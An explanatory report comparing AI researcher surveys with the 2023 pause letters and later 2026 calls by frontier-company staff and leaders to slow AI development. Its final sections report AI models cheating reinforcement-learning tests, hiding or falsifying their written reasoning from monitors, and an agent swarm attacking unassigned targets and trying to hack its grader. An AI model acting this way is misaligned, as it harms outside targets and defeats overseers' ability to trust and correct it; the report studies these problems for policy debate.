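AI progress brings researchers funding, jobs and interesting problems, and critics often suspect that this makes them reluctant to slow down. Respondents are unlikely to give self-interest as a reason, so there is little direct evidence. Their answers on risk offer little support for the suspicion. In 2023 the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% both in industry and in academia. If people in industry were playing down the danger to protect their jobs, their estimate would probably be lower.

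Among the researchers interviewed in 2025, those at frontier companies said their leaders encouraged them to discuss self-improving AI. Academics were more likely to see the subject as a risk to their reputation, and one doctoral student said people who raised it could be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A frontier researcher thought academics avoided it for fear of losing funding. More sceptical participants noted that companies have a financial reason to exaggerate what their systems can do, since they depend on investors.

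People also choose their employers partly because of what they already believe. Participants at the companies said "deep believers" in AI often leave academia to join those companies. Someone who thinks advanced AI is dangerous and inevitable may take such a job to help make it safer, and would then have a reason to want at least that company to stay ahead.

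## The pause letters and how they compare with the surveys

In March 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and many other researchers signed a letter calling on AI companies to stop training their largest systems for at least six months. That October, about 65% of those who answered the AI Impacts survey's question on speed wanted AI to progress at its current rate or faster. The letter and the survey seem to contradict each other, mostly because people read a signature as if it were a survey answer.

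### What the letters asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted every major developer to take part in a way outsiders could verify, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

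The institute wrote that it did not mean a pause on AI development in general. It wanted researchers to make existing systems more accurate, easier to interpret and more trustworthy. It also wanted some work to speed up, including creating new regulators, tracking large pools of computing power and publicly funding safety research.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several other organisations. The other signatories first saw it when asked to sign. The institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run to decide which systems were "more powerful than GPT-4". It admitted that the new rules would take longer than six months, but hoped that rival companies would use the pause to agree on how to proceed more safely.

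The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning about extinction, followed in May 2023. It did not ask for a slowdown, but critics have tended to group it with the March letter. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a study of how to evaluate generative AI, calls both "the Pause letters". Counting the May signatories as supporters of a pause attributes to them a policy they never endorsed.

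In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a much stronger demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would end only with strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build such systems safely and controllably.

Supporters still presented this as moderate. In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), Russell said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a requirement for adequate safety measures. Hardin also wrote that the signatories wanted controllable AI tools for health, energy and education rather than a general slowdown. Russell's description understates the proposal, since the statement calls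 for a "prohibition" and sets no date for lifting it. But a signatory could still want most kinds of AI to progress quickly.

### Who signed

The March letter had more than 1,100 signatures when Kahn (2023) reported on it for Fortune on 29 March. Two days later, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* put the count at over 1,800. A PDF from the Future of Life Institute shows 27,565 signatures on 5 May 2023, and the institute's website showed 31,810 in 2026. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) gave a figure of over 50,000, perhaps because it included signatures that the institute had not yet checked. The institute had to check them because someone had maliciously added the names of people who had never signed.

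None of these totals shows how many signatories were AI researchers. The institute counted over 1,500 professors, but they could have taught any subject. The PDF names about 110 prominent signatories, and judging by their job titles, roughly a third of them worked on AI. Those who did include Bart Selman, a former president of AAAI, and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. The others include several physicists, a documentary film-maker and a children's author. Since the institute chose these names for their prominence, the share of AI researchers among all signatories could be quite different.

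Very few signatories worked at the leading AI companies. *Request to AGI organizations*, a post on the online forum LessWrong from the weeks after the letter, counted seven research scientists and engineers at DeepMind, none at Anthropic and probably none at OpenAI. An earlier version of the post counted one at OpenAI, but a reader couldn't find any other trace of that person.

The Center for AI Safety's statement had a shorter and more specialised list of signatories. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers working in AI had signed it, but did not give the number in each group.

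The 2025 statement had the broadest appeal. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories at launch, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later reported over 50,000. The statement's website has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from another group's petition, while the Future of Life Institute lists 134,015 on its main site. These last two totals are probably from different dates. Hardin names several leading AI researchers who signed but does not say how many AI researchers signed in total.

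### Opponents of the pause

Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, explained their objections in a public conversation in April 2023, published as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*. LeCun thought that delaying research was a new kind of "obscurantism", because research produces the knowledge that makes products safer. He wanted governments to regulate AI products that could endanger the public, as they do with medicines and aircraft. He also thought it was too early to work out how to make human-level AI safe, and compared it to designing seat belts for a car that doesn't exist.

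LeCun's distinction between research and products supports his case less than it seems to. In the same conversation, he said that GPT-4 was product development because OpenAI no longer revealed how its systems worked. By his own account, then, a pause on OpenAI's next model would have held back little open science. The distinction also depends on harm starting when the public gets access to a product. If a system could do serious damage during training or testing, regulators who waited for its release would be too late.

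Ng put more weight on the benefits. He expected models better than GPT-4 to help many people in education and health care, and thought a pause would delay this. He also pointed out that newer models, trained to follow instructions, produced less toxic text than older ones, so he favored extra safety research over a pause. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (2023), a letter to his readers, he called the pause unworkable without government intervention, which he thought would be even worse for competition and innovation.

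Ng's other main argument was that a six-month pause would make little difference because AGI was decades away. Such a pause adds 1% to the wait if AGI is 50 years away, but 10% if it is five years away, and in the second case researchers would have much more relevant systems to study during the pause. AI has since progressed faster than most researchers expected in 2023, which weakens Ng's argument considerably.

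Some critics wanted stricter treatment of AI companies. The letter's first reference is "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, responded within days. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as agreeing with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that reveal AI-generated media. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed these recommendations. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* blames the harms of AI on the people and corporations that deploy it, and calls for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

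Ng recommended Bender's critique of the pause letter to his readers because both thought the letter exaggerated what AI could do. But Ng wanted progress to continue, while Bender and her colleagues wanted governments to hold companies to account. Opposition to the letter is therefore weak evidence that a researcher wants faster AI progress.

Other critics accused some signatories of hoping to hold back their competitors, according to *Measuring the Machine*, which also notes that several signatories were executives who could have paused their own companies' work. The BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good* mentions that Elon Musk, who signed in March, had launched an AI business by July. This is a fair reason to doubt Musk's commitment to a pause, but little reason to doubt that of the professors who signed.

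Two other open letters from 2023 were more optimistic about AI. BCS, the British professional body for computing, organised one stating that AI was "not an existential threat to humanity" and would be a force for good if people made the right decisions about it. More than 1,370 people had signed by the time BCS published it. BCS thought that attempts to halt development would fail because some countries and organisations would ignore them, giving bad actors an advantage. The signatories still asked for professional standards, a code of conduct and "fully resourced regulation", and did not ask for faster progress. Like those of the pause letter, they came from a mixture of backgrounds. The selected names in BCS's *The future of AI* include the chair of its specialist group on AI and the chairman of Z/Yen, a commercial company.

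The other letter came from researchers who had held leadership positions in AAAI. They offered a "balanced perspective on managing the progress in the field", pointed to uses such as cancer screening, and wanted researchers, governments and companies to manage the risks together. They, too, were closer to supporting continued development under supervision than to calling for acceleration.

### Why people signed

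Struckman and Kupiec, two students at MIT, wondered whether the signatories of the March letter really agreed with it. They e-mailed 143 early signatories, made up of the first hundred with public addresses and nearly everyone on the early list with a link to MIT. Of these, 37 (26%) took part, 21 in interviews and the rest through online questionnaires. Participants came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

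Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a pause when they signed. Several thought it was unrealistic or the wrong step, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, said he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole text.

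What they shared was a belief that companies were developing AI too fast and too carelessly, and they wanted to say so in public. Struckman and Kupiec describe three audiences that signatories had in mind:

- Some hoped to help the developers. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious in a market that punished delay.
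- Others were trying to reach regulators. The robot ethicist Alan Winfield said that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but regulators would.
- Many wanted the public to pay attention. Joe Kwon, who worked on making models behave reliably in unfamiliar situations, said he would be happy with this effect even if the moratorium failed.

Their proposals also varied widely. James Koppel, who was mainly worried about extinction, thought nobody could safely develop systems more powerful than GPT-4. Alessandro Perilli, the head of a British research company, wanted outsiders to be able to examine OpenAI's data and training methods, but didn't want OpenAI to stop what it was doing. Barto wanted strong regulation of industry that left research alone. If asked the AI Impacts question on speed, they might well have given three different answers.

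Many of the dangers the signatories discussed were familiar ones, such as misinformation, fraud and the concentration of power. Most of them also raised the loss of jobs. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey ranked several of these dangers above a catastrophe from a powerful system with the wrong goals. The main worries of many signatories therefore seem to have been fairly typical of their field.

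The study is good evidence that people signed for different reasons, but poor evidence of how common each reason was. The Future of Life Institute had personally invited many of the early signatories, who may have been less committed to a pause than people who later sought out the letter themselves. Signatories with mixed feelings may also have been especially keen to explain their views to the two student interviewers. In April 2023, LeCun had similarly guessed that few signatories believed AI would suddenly eliminate humanity and that others had concerns he considered more reasonable.

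### What followed

No pause took place. The letter caused a lively debate but did not affect the industry's pace, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

The letter did better at attracting attention, which many of Struckman and Kupiec's participants had wanted. The Future of Life Institute reported that UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had used the letter to urge governments to adopt its principles on AI ethics. The British government announced a global summit on AI safety for that autumn. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the letter had had more impact than he expected. It is unclear how much of this was due to the letter, because ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject and the statement on extinction risk followed only two months later.

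### A count without a denominator

The pause letter, like the 2026 employee statement, has no total to compare its signatures against, so nobody can convert the number of signatures into a percentage of AI researchers.

AI Impacts compiled a list of about 21,800 authors for its survey. If 35% of them preferred slower progress, the same share as among respondents, the list included about 7,600 such people. Several thousand AI researchers could therefore have signed the letter while most of their colleagues preferred the current speed or a higher one. Even if all 1,500 professors had been on the list, which is very unlikely, they would have made up only 7% of it.

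The 7% would not mean that the other 93% opposed a pause, since many of them probably never considered signing. Comparing the letters by number of signatures is also pointless without a denominator. The pause letter has about 23 times as many signatures as the BCS letter had at publication, but the Future of Life Institute ran a worldwide campaign with famous supporters and kept collecting names for years.

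Famous signatories make the difference between letters and surveys seem even larger. A newspaper is far more likely to mention Bengio's signature than a doctoral student's, whereas a survey counts each of them once. The institute approached hundreds of leading researchers and industry figures before it published the letter. The famous signatures show that some leading researchers were concerned about speed, but not how widely other researchers shared that concern.

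### Different proposals at different times

The letters and surveys also concerned different things.

| Text | What would slow down or stop | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| AI Impacts question, October 2023 | All AI projects equally, if the respondent chose a slower speed | Five years |
| AAAI question, published in March 2025 | Research aimed at AGI | Until people can fully control such systems |
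| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |

The March 2023 letter proposed much less than any of the others. If training the very largest models accounted for a fifth of all AI progress, stopping it for six months would reduce total progress over five years by about 2%. The true effect could be larger, because other researchers build on those models, but someone who wanted this pause could still reasonably say they wanted AI as a whole to progress at its "current" speed. The letter also called for more safety research, which a slower speed in the AI Impacts question, taken literally, would have held back.

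The superintelligence statement is the closest match to the AAAI question, since both concern halting a line of research until a safety condition is met. A researcher could still support one and oppose the other. Superintelligence is more advanced than AGI by most definitions, so prohibiting it might restrict less current research. The statement's condition of "broad scientific consensus" is also less demanding than the AAAI question's condition of full control. But the statement requires public support as well, so the prohibition could remain after scientists were satisfied.

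The survey that Sandle reported in November 2026 is the closest in subject to the pause letter, because it was about frontier development. A majority of respondents favored slowing or stopping it.

Timing also matters for the comparison with the AI Impacts survey. The six-month pause the institute had asked for, counted from the date of the letter, would have ended on 22 September 2023. AI Impacts announced its survey on 5 October, so the pause would already have been over when respondents considered the next five years. By then, someone who had wanted a short pause after the release of GPT-4 might have thought that it was too late for one, or that governments had begun to respond.

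Signatories who change their minds in this way stay on the list unless they ask the organisers to remove their names, which few do, so the total usually only rises. Repeated surveys can show a fall in support because each one records what people think at the time.

### What a signature costs and signals

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey answered in private and were paid. Signatories of the pause letter put their names, and usually their employers' names, to a controversial text. Some AI researchers who wanted a pause must have decided that signing was unwise, especially those at companies the letter criticised.

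The absence of signatures from OpenAI and Anthropic is hard to interpret. Readers of *Request to AGI organizations* wondered whether the companies had told staff not to sign or the staff disagreed. The employee statement *Pacing the Frontier* shows that anonymity matters to AI company staff. In a copy from 28 July 2026, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, had withheld their names.

A public signature can also have benefits. It puts a little-known academic on the same list as Bengio and Russell, and it helps to draw attention to a cause. Someone may therefore sign even if they don't want the proposal to succeed. Let q be the chance that the letter leads to a pause and v the value of a pause to the signatory, which can be negative. Let a be the value of the attention and c the personal cost of signing. It then makes sense to sign if

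q × v + a > c

Suppose a researcher thinks a pause would do harm, so that v is −10, but sees only a 1% chance of it happening. If a is 2 and c is 1, the left side comes to 1.9 and the researcher should sign. If the chance of a pause were 20%, the left side would fall to 0 and the researcher should refuse. (The numbers are arbitrary, and only their relative sizes matter.)

One person who commented on *Request to AGI organizations* had signed a pause letter to get the government and the public thinking about how to regulate AI, but might not have signed if a pause had been a likely result. People have much less reason to answer an anonymous survey strategically, because one answer among hundreds attracts no attention. Surveys are therefore the better guide to how fast researchers want AI to progress, while signatures show more about what they are prepared to do in public.

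### One researcher, three answers

A university researcher who develops systems that read medical scans might believe that a few companies are training very large models faster than anyone can test them. She might also think that most AI research is useful and fairly safe, and doubt that anyone will ever prove that an AGI system is fully under control.

In March 2023 she signs the pause letter. The pause it calls for would last six months and affect only the few companies that worry her. She hopes the letter will get regulators' attention, and she would be pleased with that even if no company paused.

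In October 2023, AI Impacts asked an AI researcher which speed of AI progress would make her most optimistic. The question covered all AI projects, including her own, and she didn't want hospitals to wait longer for better tools. She chose "current speed".

In the AAAI survey she opposes a halt to AGI research that would last until people can fully control such systems. She thinks full control may be impossible, so she sees this as a permanent ban. She also works on systems that keep learning after their initial training, and she can't tell whether that would count as AGI research.

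Her three answers follow from the same beliefs. She would contradict herself only if she answered the same proposal differently at about the same time, for example by signing the letter because she wanted a pause on the largest models and telling a pollster the next day that such a pause would be harmful. AI Impacts published its data without names, so nobody can check how many signatories gave answers like hers.

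### The disagreements that remain

Some of these disagreements would remain even if the questions were worded more carefully. The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's statement treated extinction from AI as a serious risk, whereas the BCS letter stated that AI was not an existential threat. Ng thought it implausible that AI would escape human control "for decades or maybe centuries", while Bengio and Russell thought the danger was serious enough to act on in 2023.

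They also disagree about the burden of proof. The Future of Life Institute wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. LeCun preferred to try products on a small scale and stop those that cause real harm. He pointed out that early cars had poor brakes and no seat belts, and that people made them safer step by step. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg who signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that with AI "you only have one shot" in some possible futures. LeCun's approach works well if the first failures are small enough to learn from, but if the first serious failure could be irreversible, developers have to be cautious earlier, when there is less evidence to justify it.

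People also disagree about whether anyone could enforce a pause, and the answer depends partly on its length. BCS expected a pause to give bad actors an advantage. The Future of Life Institute replied to such concerns that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That is a reasonable defence of the 2023 letter, but it doesn't apply to the 2025 statement, which sets no time limit. A prohibition that might last for decades would give rivals plenty of time, so its supporters need some way to detect and stop secret projects.

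Finally, researchers disagree about how fast AI should progress. Even when AI Impacts asked them all the same question in the same month, they split almost evenly between favoring slower and faster progress.

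## Calls to slow down from inside the frontier companies in 2026

Hardly anyone at the leading AI companies signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but on 28 July 2026 more than a thousand of their employees published a statement on pacing AI development. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress, and the heads of several rival companies agreed. In November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their strongest models were safe to release, and Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training its next one.

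### What the July statement asked for

The main worry behind *Pacing the Frontier* is that automated AI research could make AI improve faster than people can understand or control it. Society may then need to slow development to gain time. But competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

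The request is to prepare for a slowdown that may never happen. Fortune (2026) accurately described it as a request for tools to slow AI down "if it ever becomes necessary". It sets no date or speed for a slowdown and no condition for using the tools. The CBS News headline *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* overstated the request.

Some signatories did not object to the current pace of development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not believe the pace was dangerous yet, but called having the option to slow down a "no-brainer". His view would be consistent with answering "current speed" in the AI Impacts survey.

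OpenAI also placed the problem in the future, saying in its official response that it believes AI development may "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). A week later, US congressman Gottheimer endorsed the statement but also called for mandatory rules on AI, which the signatories had not requested (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*).

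### Why companies don't want to slow down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by acting selfishly although both would do better if they cooperated. In a simple version, two rival companies can each slow down or continue. The numbers below show what each outcome is worth to one of them, on an arbitrary scale.

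| | Rival slows down | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Company continues | 4 | 1 |

Whatever its rival does, each company gains one point by continuing. So both continue and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each. Promises don't help, because each company would gain by breaking its own. A penalty works if a company that cheats loses more than one point on average. If inspectors catch every cheat, a penalty just above 1 point is enough, but if they catch only one in ten, it must exceed 10. Better inspection methods would make an agreement much easier to enforce, which is a good reason to develop them early.

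Some signatories seem to have had a more hopeful situation in mind. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at the labs in China and the US all see that the others also want to slow down. He could be right if a company that continued alone would also endanger itself, making that outcome worth 2 to it instead of 4. Each company would then prefer to slow down as long as its rival did the same.

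Let p be the chance that the rival slows down. Slowing down is then worth 3p on average and continuing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so slowing down is better whenever p is more than one half. A public statement signed by employees of both companies can raise p. In the prisoner's dilemma, raising p would not change the better choice, because continuing is better at any value of p.

### Who signed

A copy of *Pacing the Frontier* from 28 July, the day it was published, gives the number of signatories by employer. The percentages below are calculated from those numbers.

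| Employer | Signatories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

Most employees probably didn't sign, even at Anthropic, which had the most signatures. The companies' headcounts for that day are not available, so the share of staff who signed can only be estimated. In November, Amodei (2026) mentioned in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had recruited thousands of people since its founding. If at least 2,000 of them worked there in July, no more than 27% of the staff had signed. The list later grew to 1,386 names. If Anthropic still accounted for 47% of them, about 650 of its employees had signed, or at most a third of the staff.

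The share was certainly far lower at Google, which employs well over 100,000 people. Most of them don't work on AI, so the share among staff at its AI laboratories would be a fairer comparison.

It is also impossible to count the researchers among the signatories, because many gave no job title or only "Member of Technical Staff", which the companies use for both researchers and engineers. Others work in sales or recruitment, and one is a lawyer at OpenAI.

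Anthropic's large share of the signatures may reflect whom it hires more than what its staff have seen. Amodei wrote that many people joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. These people were probably more worried about AI than most of their field before they saw any unreleased model, so their signatures are weak evidence of what a typical researcher would think with the same access.

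Their financial interests are harder to assess. Many employees of AI companies own shares or options in their employer, which a slowdown could make less valuable, and a warning that might cost the speaker money deserves some extra credit. But a slowdown could also protect a leading company from competitors, and its employees would then have less to lose.

### What the signatories thought

Seventy signatories, about 6%, had added a personal comment to the July copy. They probably felt more strongly about the subject than the rest, but they still disagreed considerably.

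Some wanted much more than the statement requests. Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misaligned AI at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. David Clyde, who works on training OpenAI's models, feared every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called trying to build AI smarter than humans without knowing how to control it "insane and suicidal".

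Others supported the research but had serious doubts about using its results. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, considered deliberate pacing a heavy-handed measure that the world might never need. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, thought it could do more harm than good, but preferred a carefully planned attempt to one that governments improvised in a crisis. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI into a few hands. For Grace Atwood of Anthropic, slowing down meant moving more of the industry's effort into safety, not doing less research and development.

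A few comments include first-hand evidence about automated AI research. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that Claude did more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments, and that this had significantly sped up the company's progress. He was unsure whether the effect would level off. His colleague Alex Cloud had written his own code a year earlier but now gave Claude high-level instructions and let it run the experiments. These accounts are good evidence that AI had already sped up research at one company.

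### Amodei's call for slower progress

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in early September. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals* reports that he had earlier left OpenAI for Anthropic and now accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon had signed the July statement, which made a moderate request, before he decided to leave the industry.

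Coxon, who left Anthropic, said that people building AI systems earnestly believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their developers intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and estimated the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10% (Trent, 2026, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*).

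A few days later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He was convinced by two developments. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. The damage was minor, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

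He proposed a plan with three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess both its models and the way it trains them.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
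3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which lets outsiders see whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down but doesn't slow anything down on its own. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination in the second step would be legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law is one likely obstacle, since it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, had mentioned the same obstacle in her comment on the July statement.

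Amodei did not want to halt training or technical progress. He thought pausing made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He wrote that today's models are an almost endless source of insight, and that using an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

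This is a reasonable case for slowing down later rather than earlier, but it covers only one use of the time a pause would provide. Governments could have used a pause in 2023 to work on verification methods, which the July signatories say the world still lacks.

His timetable is also hard to reconcile with his plan. On that timetable, the danger could arrive 6 to 12 months after September 2026, or as early as March 2027. Legislatures seldom move that quickly, and international negotiations are usually slower still. If he is right about the danger, the companies' own decisions matter most in the short term.

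The other companies' leaders responded within hours. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to give outside evaluators access as well. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops AI, wrote that "Dario is right". *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, also agreed on the need for a slower pace.

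Their agreement is somewhat credible because, as Anthropic's rivals, they have little reason to protect its lead. But agreeing on social media did not commit any of them to a particular speed. Musk is also not entirely independent, because Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres.

### Who would gain from a slowdown

Many critics suspected a commercial motive. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, whom Berkowitz quotes, thought Amodei was arguing for an end to open-source AI and for concentrating enormous power in Anthropic. Trent thought talk of slowing the "frontier" worked as a barrier to competitors.

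Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he noted that Anthropic was winning that competition, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to go public. He questioned whether the AI industry should police itself, even if Amodei's concern was genuine.

The effect of a slowdown on competition would depend on how the rules were designed. If every company progressed at half its current speed, a rival three months behind the leader would need six months to reach the leader's present level, which would give the leader longer to profit from its advantage. A rule that applied only to models that advance the frontier would shrink that advantage, because it would delay the leader while the others caught up.

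A large company can also absorb the cost of audits and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up. Applying the same rules to models that anyone can download could make those models much harder to publish, as Palihapitiya feared. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason for someone else to write the rules, but it doesn't show that AI is developing at a safe speed. Coxon, who had given up his job, also thought the danger was real.

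### China and the problem of verification

Employees who signed the July statement disagreed about China. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, insisted that the US should keep its edge and not slow down while competitors advanced. His colleague Alex Zhao thought that American companies could coordinate fairly easily, and that an arms race with China was the much larger threat. Michael Thiessen, a software engineer at Google, wrote that China had indicated that it wanted to collaborate on safety.

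Amodei's plan makes such collaboration harder in one respect, because he wants the US to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its limits on exports to China. Berkowitz quotes Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, calling on the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to "adversarial nations like China". A Chinese official could easily see a slowdown on these terms as a way to keep China behind. Amodei would reply that the US can slow down only if it is far enough ahead to give up some of its lead. That argument is sound for an American audience but gives China little reason to take part.

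The two governments have made some progress. In November, Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline requires much less trust than a slowdown, because neither side has to give anything up.

Limits on AI may be harder to verify than limits on nuclear arms. Inspectors can count missiles and seal a store of uranium. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether its chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Limits on automated research would be harder still to check, because inspectors would need to know which model had done a piece of research and what the research was for. Evaluators with an employee's access could find out, but few governments would readily let people chosen by a rival state see their companies' most valuable secrets.

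Support from the US government is also uncertain. On the weekend of Amodei's essay, President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns about AI, according to The Times of Israel. But Amodei wrote in November that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The administration seems more willing to accept outside checks than a slowdown.

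### Doubts about releasing the strongest models

Mills (2026) reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than those they had released, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be made safe enough for the public. The report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates.

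Two technical problems made the models hard to control. The first comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests. A model can also earn the reward by cheating, and more capable models find more ways to cheat.

The second problem is that cheating is becoming harder to detect. Researchers used to look for it by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. According to Mills, the most advanced internal models now show less of this reasoning, and some have hidden it or written a misleading version. A developer who relies on both methods could therefore train a model to cheat without noticing.

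Some of the people Mills interviewed thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Staff were also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

Keeping models internal would protect the public from misuse by customers, but it would do little about automated research, which takes place inside the companies, and it could make oversight harder. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned in his July comment that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced capabilities into private systems that outsiders can't examine. An Anthropic spokesperson also told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

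The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither spokesperson disputed the basic concern. Several employees still feared that executives would put profits first, and some thought executives no longer grasped how serious the risks were.

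Parts of the news report are easy to believe because the public has seen both the ability of unreleased models and their potential for harm. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face attack. It is much less certain how many employees have lost confidence. The report had more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story, but the two companies employ thousands of people, and some of the sources were outside the companies. The people most worried about a model may also have been the most willing to talk to a reporter.

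### Whether any company has slowed down

According to Berkowitz, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. It had also paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face attack. Both were responses to particular dangers, and Astra was on the market by autumn.

Anthropic announced a more deliberate delay on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic’s next model slips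 to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees were also moving to safety work.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is fair if the lead is three months, since six weeks is about half of it. But a company that puts off pretraining can still improve its existing models through reinforcement learning, which Mills describes as one of the main sources of recent progress. Anthropic's overall progress may therefore have slowed by less than six weeks.

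Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Share prices can move for many reasons in one morning, but the rise doesn't suggest that investors expected the delay to cost the company much.

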